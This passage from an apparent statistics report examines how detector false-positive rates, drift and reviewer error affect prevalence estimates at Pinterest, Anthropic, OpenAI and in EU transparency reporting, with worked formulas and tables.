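The first term is sampling error, which falls with a longer wait because the set is larger. The second is drift, which grows with the wait. Their sum is smallest at

**T = √(2f(1 − f) / (Bτ²))**

where the two terms are equal. If drift contributes more than sampling error, the company should relabel more often with smaller sets. If it contributes less, larger sets are better. With a τ of 0.01 points, the formula gives:

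| Monthly budget | Best time between validation sets | Typical error in f |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random negatives | 14 months | 0.038 points |
| 10,000 random negatives | 4.5 months | 0.021 points |
| 100,000 random negatives | 1.4 months | 0.012 points |
| 100 flagged items | 1.3 months | 0.012 points |

The 20% target for prevalence allows a typical error of about 0.009 points, so even 100,000 random negatives a month would be too few. About 250 flagged items a month would be enough. Drift also makes pooling weekly labels over a year less useful, because the oldest labels reflect an outdated f.

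The drift τ is hard to measure. With 107 flagged items from each of two months, the difference in f is uncertain by about 0.026 points. Real changes are also often sudden, so a new chatbot model, detector version or policy should trigger relabeling regardless of the schedule.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two regular checks on the company's AI labeler. One measures its accuracy on the newest items in a set labeled by experts, to detect changes in content. The other reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of that set, so it needs no new human labels, and a change in the result points to a technical fault. Neither check measures f on live traffic, because Pinterest deliberately fills the expert set with rare content and difficult cases.

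### Reusing error rates for another AI model

A company with several chatbots might validate its detector on one and use the same error rates for the others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this kind of reuse with AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. If the error rates come from model B and the analyst applies them to model A, the corrected estimate for A is wrong by

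**[π(r_A − r_B) + (1 − π)(f_A − f_B)] / J_B**

where π is the true share for model A (here, its share of correct answers). Collecting more labels from model B does not reduce this error.

In Fiedler's simulations, model B was five percentage points more accurate than model A. In one set, J was 0.3 for model A and between 0.3 and 0.6 for model B. The bias in the shared correction grew with the difference in J. At a difference of 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. In another set, the difference in J stayed at 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J. With labels from both models, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time throughout.

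Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. The table shows each method's estimate of the difference, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
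| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with labels from both | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction favoured the wrong model, and by a larger margin than the raw scores did. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so applying Qwen's rates to Gemma made Gemma look much worse than it was. Using each model's own rates removed the confident error, but J for Gemma was only 0.09 with this judge, and the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction of the difference but overestimated its size.

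Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before using a shared correction. The interval for the difference in J must include zero, but Fiedler says this is not sufficient. On the maths questions, both judges passed this check. The true difference between the models was +0.3 points, but the shared correction gave −8.9 with one judge and −5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

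Checking J works even less well when the harm is rare. If f is 0.10% for one chatbot and 0.12% for another, J barely changes, from 0.8990 to 0.8988, but the second chatbot's estimated prevalence is 22% too high. A ten-point difference in recall would change J far more but shift the estimate by only about 11%. A company measuring a rare harm should therefore compare f between chatbots directly.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, assume that f and r carry over to the new data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) supports their conclusion when only the share of positives changes, finding that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. But that test does not show whether error rates carry over from one AI model to another.

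Labeling a fresh sample of flagged items from each chatbot would show whether a particular detector's f differs between them. Reviewers would need to label about 214 flagged items per chatbot to measure the difference to within 0.018 points. But 107 from the new chatbot are enough to estimate its own f for the 20% target, so for a single estimate, replacing the old rate takes fewer labels than testing it. Testing makes more sense if the company plans to reuse the rate many times.

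### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers have false-positive rates too. If they wrongly call a share a of harmless items harmful and miss a share b of harmful ones, a directly labeled random sample gives a prevalence of

**(1 − b)π + a(1 − π)**

The flag-rate equation also applies to the reviewers if we treat them as the detector. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and reviewers catch every harmful item but also call 0.1% of harmless items harmful, the measured prevalence is 0.2%. More labels only make the estimate of 0.2% more precise. To keep this error below 20% of the true prevalence, reviewers can mislabel at most one harmless item in 5,000.

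A second review can fix much of this with few extra labels. In a random sample of 96,000 items, the first reviewers would call about 192 harmful, and half of those labels would be wrong. Experts can correct those errors by checking only the 192 items, but they would not find harmful items that the first reviewers missed.

Labeling only flagged items is much less sensitive to reviewer error. Suppose reviewers call 5% of the detector's false alarms harmful. In a million items there are 999 false alarms, so about 50 get the wrong label, compared with 999 wrong labels if reviewers read all million items and mislabeled 0.1% of the harmless ones. The estimated prevalence rises by about 6%. With precision P, the general formula for the relative error is

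**a(1 − P)/P − b**

where a and b are now the reviewers' error rates on flagged items. Those rates will usually be higher than on random traffic, because flagged items are harder to judge.

Harmful items that reviewers miss also raise the false-positive rate measured on a random validation set. If reviewers label 10% of harmful items as harmless, the detector still correctly flags most of those items, but the flags count as false positives. The measured false-positive rate then rises from 0.100% to 0.109%. With recall unchanged, the corrected prevalence falls by 10%.

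Public test sets can contain the same mistake. *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that nobody has fully checked its benign data, so its false-positive rates may be slightly too high. A single unsafe response in 10,000 could account for a rate of 0.01%. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another safety detector, finds that a notable portion of its false positives have debatable labels. Some of the prompts labelled safe in its benchmark are questions about lethal methods or covert poisoning. But correcting labels only where the detector and the benchmark disagree would favour the detector, because the errors they share would remain.

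### Single reviewers, majority votes and AI labelers

Dobi and colleagues compared labels from several kinds of labeler with expert labels in two policy areas at Pinterest. They published only how each kind's results differed from those of a single review by a trained non-expert, and the differences are shown here in percentage points. Higher recall and a lower false-positive rate are better.

| Labeler | Area A: recall | Area A: false-positive rate | Area B: recall | Area B: false-positive rate |
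|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

In area A, the AI majority missed more harm than a single human reviewer but raised fewer false alarms. In area B, it did about as well as a single reviewer. The instructions may partly explain these results, because Pinterest had tuned them to reduce false positives in area A, and experts had not yet reviewed them for area B.

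The differences also imply a minimum false-positive rate for human reviewers. A false-positive rate cannot be negative, so if some labelers' rate was 2.7 points lower than a single reviewer's in area A, that reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. Reviewers probably do much better on random traffic, which contains fewer difficult cases than the expert sets. If their rate were still 2.7% there, false positives would outnumber real cases by about 27 to 1 for a harm that affects one item in a thousand.

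A majority vote removes most errors only if reviewers make them independently. If three reviewers each mislabeled 2.7% of harmless items at random, their majority would be wrong on only about 0.2%. In area A, the human majority improved on a single reviewer by 1.9 points, which leaves an error rate of at least 0.8%. This suggests that the same difficult items mislead several reviewers, so more votes would leave many of these errors in place.

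Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on adult content, using an expert set with roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives. A majority vote of three people again did better than one person, with recall 4.0 points higher and a false-positive rate 2.8 points lower. The AI results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5's false-positive rate was 0.5 points lower than a single reviewer's when the prompt was tuned to minimise it, but 16.5 points higher with a more balanced prompt.

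### Simulated moderators

Reviewer error also adds random variation, even when analysts know the error rates exactly. In a master's thesis from Vilnius University, *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) simulated a marketplace in which moderators check listings for counterfeits. The true prevalence ranged from 0.1% to 10%, and the moderators wrongly rejected 5% to 20% of the genuine listings they checked. Leipus corrected for their errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Moderator accuracy affected interval width more than the machine-learning classifier's quality did, and it affected variance more than prevalence did.

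If 0.1% of listings were counterfeit, moderators with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would reject about 55 genuine listings for every counterfeit they caught. By the variance formula, estimating that prevalence to within 20% from a random sample would take about 6.4 million of their labels, compared with 96,000 from perfect moderators.

The bias in Leipus's simulations stayed near zero, but the correction used the moderators' true error rates, which a real company would have to estimate. If an analyst took the same moderators' false-positive rate to be 5.1% instead of 5.0%, the estimated prevalence would be about −0.02%. The simulations therefore show how much reviewer error worsens the estimate in the most favourable case, when the error rates are known.

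### Borderline items

Some reviewer errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. Dobi and colleagues say that experts who examine the AI labeler's false positives at Pinterest rarely find clearly benign content. Most of the false positives are close to the policy line. Pinterest still counts them as errors because it wants the figure to follow the written policy.

Suppose 300 of the 999 false alarms in the running example are borderline. On a strict reading of the policy they are harmless, and the prevalence is 0.100%. On a broad reading they are harmful, and the prevalence is 0.133% if recall is still 90%. More labels would make either figure more precise, but they cannot show which reading is right. A company can give reviewers a separate "borderline" label and publish both figures.

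Disagreement between reviewers is a useful warning of this problem, but raw agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. Tian and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If two reviewers each call half of the flagged items harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If each calls 0.2% of random traffic harmful, they would agree on 99.6% by chance, so 99.8% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

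Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. Reviewers can all misread the policy in the same way, so a high kappa does not prove that the labels are right. Comparing their labels with experts' labels can reveal a shared misreading.

Policies also change. If a company adopted the broad reading, its measured prevalence would rise by a third even if users behaved as before. When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the existing expert set under the new rules and record which items move between harmless and harmful. Relabeling an old random sample of flagged items in the same way would show how much of the rise in prevalence came from the new wording.

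## How precisely are the error rates of deployed detectors known?

To check a published prevalence figure, we need to know how people chose the negatives they labeled, how many they labeled, and how many of those the detector flagged. Pinterest has described its measurement system in detail but publishes neither count.

### Pinterest's daily sample

At Pinterest the detector is an AI labeler, which reads only a sample of posts. For each policy area, the system draws 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day, and each post's chance of selection depends on a weight:

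**w = C × (s^γ + ε)**

C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps low-scoring posts eligible. The exponent γ controls how strongly the score affects which posts are sampled, and Pinterest uses γ = 1. For each post, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w and keeps the posts with the smallest results. It then corrects for the uneven selection with inverse-probability weights, as Google does for YouTube.

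Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on a simulated population of 300,000 posts with a prevalence of 0.48%, using samples of 10,000 labels each. The effective sample in the table is the number of equally weighted labels that would be just as informative, divided by the actual number of labels. The harmful share for γ = 2 is calculated from the simulation's settings.

| γ | Harmful posts in sample | Effective sample | Interval width, relative to γ = 1 |
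|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | 100% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1.0 |
| 2 | about 5% | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample is harmful, but a few posts with very large weights dominate every estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest γ that finds enough positives. The effective sample size depends only on how uneven the weights are, not on how many positives are found, so it shrinks even at γ = 1, where the interval improves.

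They also simulated outdated risk scores. In the worst case, harmful posts fell from 1.9% to 0.8% of the sample and the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

In production, using the scores raised the share of positives in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. This makes the estimate of the flag rate q more precise for a given number of labels, but does not correct the AI labeler's errors.

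### What Pinterest's validation would need

People label a random subset of each day's sample to measure the AI labeler's error rates. Dobi and colleagues say they size these validation budgets by the number of negatives, but they do not report that number, the false-positive rate or the measured prevalence, which Pinterest keeps confidential.

Tian and colleagues report that replacing the majority vote of three people with AI labels cut costs more than thirtyfold. They don't say how many expert-labeled examples they used to check the AI, and they report its false-positive rates only as differences from a single human reviewer's, so we cannot calculate an exact interval for f.

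We can estimate how many labeled negatives Pinterest would need. Dobi and colleagues list the smallest change between two weekly averages that each policy area's sample can reliably detect. Their planning formula converts that change into a margin of error for one day, which implies a minimum number of positives in the daily sample. Dividing that number by the number of labels and by the rise in positives gives a minimum for measured prevalence. The last column uses the rule of three to calculate how many negatives without a false alarm would show that f is below a tenth of that minimum prevalence.

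| Policy area | Daily labels | Detectable change | Positives needed per day | Implied minimum prevalence | Clean negatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% | 620 | 0.2% | 14,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% | 530 | 0.05% | 64,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% | 900 | 0.8% | 3,600 |

These figures are rough. They assume that the letters refer to the same areas in both sets of published results, and Dobi and colleagues describe the configurations as representative rather than exact. Higher prevalence would reduce the number of negatives needed, and uneven weights would increase it. With the effective sample of 43% from the simulation, area B would need about 150,000.

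### Is a tenth the right threshold?

Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure until the estimated false-positive rate f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence q. False alarms make up f(1 − π)/q of what the AI labels as harmful, so for a rare harm, this means correcting once precision falls below about 90%.

This makes the rule much easier to check than it appears from the last column. If people review 29 randomly chosen AI positives and find no false alarms, precision is above 90% with 95% confidence. A labeler with a true precision of 95% would often fail that test, but about 200 reviews would usually be enough to show that its precision is above 90%. The daily samples should already contain several hundred positives. The reviews must use the same weights as the main estimate, because a false alarm with a risk score of 0.05 counts about 18 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

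Correcting a figure with too few labels adds more error than it removes, which is a good reason not to correct every figure. Considering only false alarms, an uncorrected figure is off by about f, the false-positive rate, while correcting it using n₀ labeled random negatives adds a standard error of about √(f/n₀). The two errors are equal when n₀ = 1/f, the sample size that contains one false positive on average. If f is 0.01%, the correction helps only with more than 10,000 random negatives.

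But the rule leaves out recall. The table shows the error in the uncorrected figure when there are no false alarms and when f is at the threshold.

| Recall | f = 0 | f = a tenth of measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +11% |
| 90% | −10% | 0% |
| 70% | −30% | −22% |

With 90% recall, the published figure is at most 10% off while the rule holds. With 70% recall, it is always at least 22% too low, and turning on the correction at the threshold would raise it by 29% from one day to the next. Dobi and colleagues recalculate the affected days when they confirm that the labeler is biased, which would limit such jumps.

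The threshold is also too loose for tracking changes. If f rose from 5% to 10% of measured prevalence, the published figure would rise by almost 6% with no change in harm, which is about the size of the changes Pinterest wants to detect. To cover this case, Pinterest also corrects the figure when the measured difference between AI and human labels approaches the smallest detectable change. This second trigger is more useful, and it needs few labels. If a tenth of AI positives are false, reviewing about 120 equally weighted positives measures the false-alarm share well enough to estimate the corrected level to within 6%, apart from errors in q and recall.

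When measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest reruns the labeler on the same posts and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts. This catches false alarms on unusual days. But if experts remove false alarms only on days with sudden rises, those days get cleaner labels than ordinary days, which biases the average downward. Checking a random sample of positives every day avoids this bias.

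### A comparison of peer reviews

Some researchers publish the counts behind their correction, so we can calculate how much the false-positive rate could have affected their results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals to study whether AI reviewers raise the same criticisms as human reviewers. Their detector, GPT-5.4, marked each of 65,704 pairs of criticisms as similar or not.

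The researchers measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs whose correct answers came from the study's experts and from manual matching. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a recall of 87.1%. It wrongly marked three of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its false-positive rate f is 3.2%, with an exact interval from 0.7% to 9.0%. The last two columns show the corrected share of similar pairs at each end of that interval, with recall held at 87.1%.

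| Source of the two criticisms | Raw rate | Published estimate (95% interval) | If f = 0.7% | If f = 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% (0 to 7.7%) | 6.2% | −3.9% |
| One human, one AI | 7.5% | 5.1% (0.3% to 9.0%) | 7.9% | −2.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% (16.2% to 25.4%) | 23.2% | 14.9% |

AI reviewers overlap with each other far more than human reviewers do at both ends of the range for f. The same f applies to every row, so an error in it mostly cancels when the overlaps are subtracted, and the difference stays between 17 and 19 percentage points. The ratio is much less certain. The published estimates imply that AI reviewers overlap about six times as much as humans, but if f were 0.7%, the ratio would be less than four.

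This assumes that f is the same for all three kinds of pair. Kim and colleagues note that their labeled set contains no pairs from two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the error rates also apply to those pairs.

The negatives were not a random sample either, because they came from criticisms that experts had singled out as unique to one AI reviewer. In 27 of the 94 negatives (29%), the two criticisms concerned the same part of the paper but made different points. Such pairs are probably the hardest to classify, and they made up only about 9% of the dissimilar pairs from two human reviewers. If all three false alarms came from those 27 negatives, f would be about 1% for human reviewers, and their corrected overlap would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%.

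The study would need about 3,400 random negatives to estimate an overlap of 3.4% to within 20%. But GPT-5.4 marked only about 1,200 of the 19,901 pairs from different human reviewers as similar. Checking about 110 of those would give the same precision and would also measure f directly on human pairs.

### An audit of AI recommenders

A correction can fail completely when it relies on one or two false alarms. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommend products, films or businesses that are not in a given catalog. The detector, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each recommended title with eight possible matches from the catalog. Ravikumar checked the detector against 201 hand-labeled titles.

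Here the "harmful" items are the invented titles, and the labeled negatives are the real ones. Ravikumar reports the judge's errors as rates, and we calculated the counts in the next table from those rates. The last column gives the lowest prevalence that the correction could measure to within 20%. It uses the exact interval for f and assumes q and recall are known without error. The table includes the peer-review study for comparison.

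| Detector's task | False alarms / negatives | f | Exact 95% interval | Raw rates measured | Lowest prevalence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar criticisms | 3 / 94 | 3.2% | 0.7% to 9.0% | 6.0% to 20.7% | 27% |
| Invented films (MovieLens) | 1 / 40 | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13.2% | 0.6% to 2.7% | 38% |
| Invented businesses (Yelp) | 6 / 52 | 11.5% | 4.4% to 23.4% | 11.6% to 38.7% | 44% |
| Invented toys (Amazon) | 9 / 37 | 24.3% | 11.8% to 41.2% | 49.3% to 61.0% | 68% |

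None of these validation sets was large enough to measure its raw rates that precisely. On MovieLens, subtracting an f of 2.5% from raw rates of 2.0%, 0.6%, 2.7% and 1.2% made three of them negative. Ravikumar called the correction unusable there and kept the raw rates as the main result.

Ravikumar blames the small number of invented films in the labeled set, only three, but those determine recall. The results on negatives come from the 40 real films, one of which the judge wrongly called invented.

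The sampling method also inflated f. Ravikumar chose which titles to label partly by an earlier verdict on whether they existed. The judge flagged four of the 43 labeled MovieLens titles as invented, or 9%, compared with about 1.6% across all its MovieLens verdicts, so false alarms were overrepresented too. Three of the four really were invented. If those four were typical, about three-quarters of the titles in the raw 1.6% were invented, which makes the average rate of invented films 1.2% and f about 0.4%. Ravikumar's own estimate of the average rate, based on the human labels, is also 1.2%, with an interval from 0.6% to 7.2%.

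The raw rates alone could have revealed the problem. The detector flagged only 0.6% of one model's film recommendations, with an interval up to 0.9%, so the false-positive rate f can't be 2.5% if it is the same for every model.

The same problem would have been harder to notice on Yelp, because the corrected rate would still have been possible. With an f of 11.5%, the correction would reduce Mistral Large's raw rate from 11.6% to about 0.1%, which is very unlikely given that the Yelp average based on human labels was 11.0%.

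Ravikumar selected the judge for its low net bias, which is the difference between the rate it reports and the rate people find on the same items. On Amazon, the judge's figure for the share of titles that exist was only 1.3 percentage points below the human figure, because nine false alarms nearly cancelled eight missed inventions. That cancellation depends on prevalence. With the same error rates, the judge would report the correct share on average only if about 55% of titles were invented. If 10% were invented, it would report about 30% as invented.

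### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic has published several figures for classifiers that block requests for help with weapons. Most are the share of traffic refused, without human labels showing which refusals were mistakes. When the harm is very rare, the refusal rate is still a useful upper limit on the false-positive rate, f.

| System | Traffic | Share refused | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
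| First prototype (2025) | Claude.ai | about 44% | not stated |
| Improved version (2025) | Claude.ai | about 1.74% | not stated |
| Chemical-weapons version (2025) | Claude.ai | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 5,000 conversations |
| Production system (December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | not stated |

The third figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers*, is the only one with a sample size. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 additional refusals. If all were false alarms, the exact interval for f would be 0.23% to 0.59%. With 95% recall, that interval would support prevalence estimates down to about 1.1%, and the harm in question is presumably far rarer.

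Anthropic's web summary of *Constitutional Classifiers* says that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The published error bars treat each system's refusal rate separately, although all the systems were tested on the same 5,000 conversations. If the classifiers only added refusals, 19 added and none removed would be very strong evidence of an increase.

The production figure comes from Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which tested a new system on live traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. A first classifier that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to one that uses more, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The paper compares this with the earlier 0.38%, but its own version of the previous design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore probably has causes other than the new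 design, such as different thresholds, models or traffic.

The same paper shows how much a flag rate can differ between data sets. The researchers set the previous design and one of its successors to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the previous design refused 0.073% and the successor refused 0.038%. If an analyst took 0.1% as the successor's false-positive rate and assumed 90% recall, the corrected prevalence in production would be −0.07%.

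For the newest system, the false-positive rate f could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is correct, to 0.05%, if no query is harmful. Labeling a small sample of flags would narrow this range considerably. If reviewers checked 100 random flags and found them all false, precision would be below 3%, and the system would be catching harm in fewer than two of every 100,000 queries.

Estimating the total would still require knowing the detector's recall on real attempts. Anthropic's tests used attacks from hired participants and automated methods, which may be harder or easier to catch than attacks in ordinary traffic.

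### OpenAI's rare conversations

OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its prevalence estimates for ChatGPT, and that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. But it doesn't report the detector's false-positive rate, precision or recall, and it doesn't give uncertainty intervals for the prevalence estimates or the number of labels behind them. It also doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for false positives.

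If the 0.01% of messages reported for possible psychosis or mania is an uncorrected flag rate, the false-positive rate f must be 0.01% or less, and in principle every flag could be false. If the figure is corrected, f could be higher, and the figure's accuracy depends on how precisely OpenAI knows f. With f = 0.01% and 90% recall, estimating the true share of messages to within 20% would take labels for about 1.2 million random negatives or about 107 flagged messages. OpenAI may well have labeled that few flagged messages, but readers can't tell.

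False alarms affect figures for users more than figures for messages. Suppose a detector judges each message separately and flags a user if it flags any of their messages that week. If f is 0.001% per message and errors are independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users who send 50 harmless messages a week. That is a third of the 0.15% reported for suicidal planning and most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis or mania.

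OpenAI also tests ChatGPT on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, but these tests measure how well ChatGPT responds, not how well the detector works. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They might agree more or less often on whether a user shows signs of psychosis, but their disagreement affects f in the same way as the borderline cases at Pinterest.

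OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. A future rise from 0.01% to 0.02% of messages could come from more illness among users, a broader definition or a less specific detector. To tell these causes apart, OpenAI would have to run the old and new detectors on the same messages and publish both sets of results.

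### What the EU requires platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the required templates. The first reports in this format from very large platforms covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. These platforms report twice a year and other services once, according to *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*.

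The templates have fields for accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each type of moderation system. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Each value is a number between 0 and 1, next to a column for explanations.

A second template holds free text of up to 5,000 characters per field. Platforms must describe how they calculated the indicators, and the instructions list the false-positive rate as one of eight examples they may discuss. Neither template has a field for the number of labels or a confidence interval. Two platforms could both report a precision of 0.95, one after checking 20 removals and the other after checking 2,000:

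| Correct removals | Reported precision | Exact 95% interval | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 75% to 99.9% | 0.0001% to 0.02% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 0.95 | 94% to 96% | 0.003% to 0.004% |

The last column assumes a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 60%, and uses

**f = rπ(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))**

The calculation must use precision, recall and prevalence for the same set of items. Readers may be able to estimate prevalence from the free-text template, which also requires a measure of exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of views. But the share of views can differ greatly from the share of posts.

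The recall figure may not be usable either. Platforms are instructed to report the accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". A platform that took this wording literally and examined only removals would always find a recall of 100%.

The European Commission encourages platforms to add a separate document explaining their methods. For each precision figure, a platform could state how many removals it checked, how it chose them and how many were correct. For recall, it would need the same details about content it did not remove.
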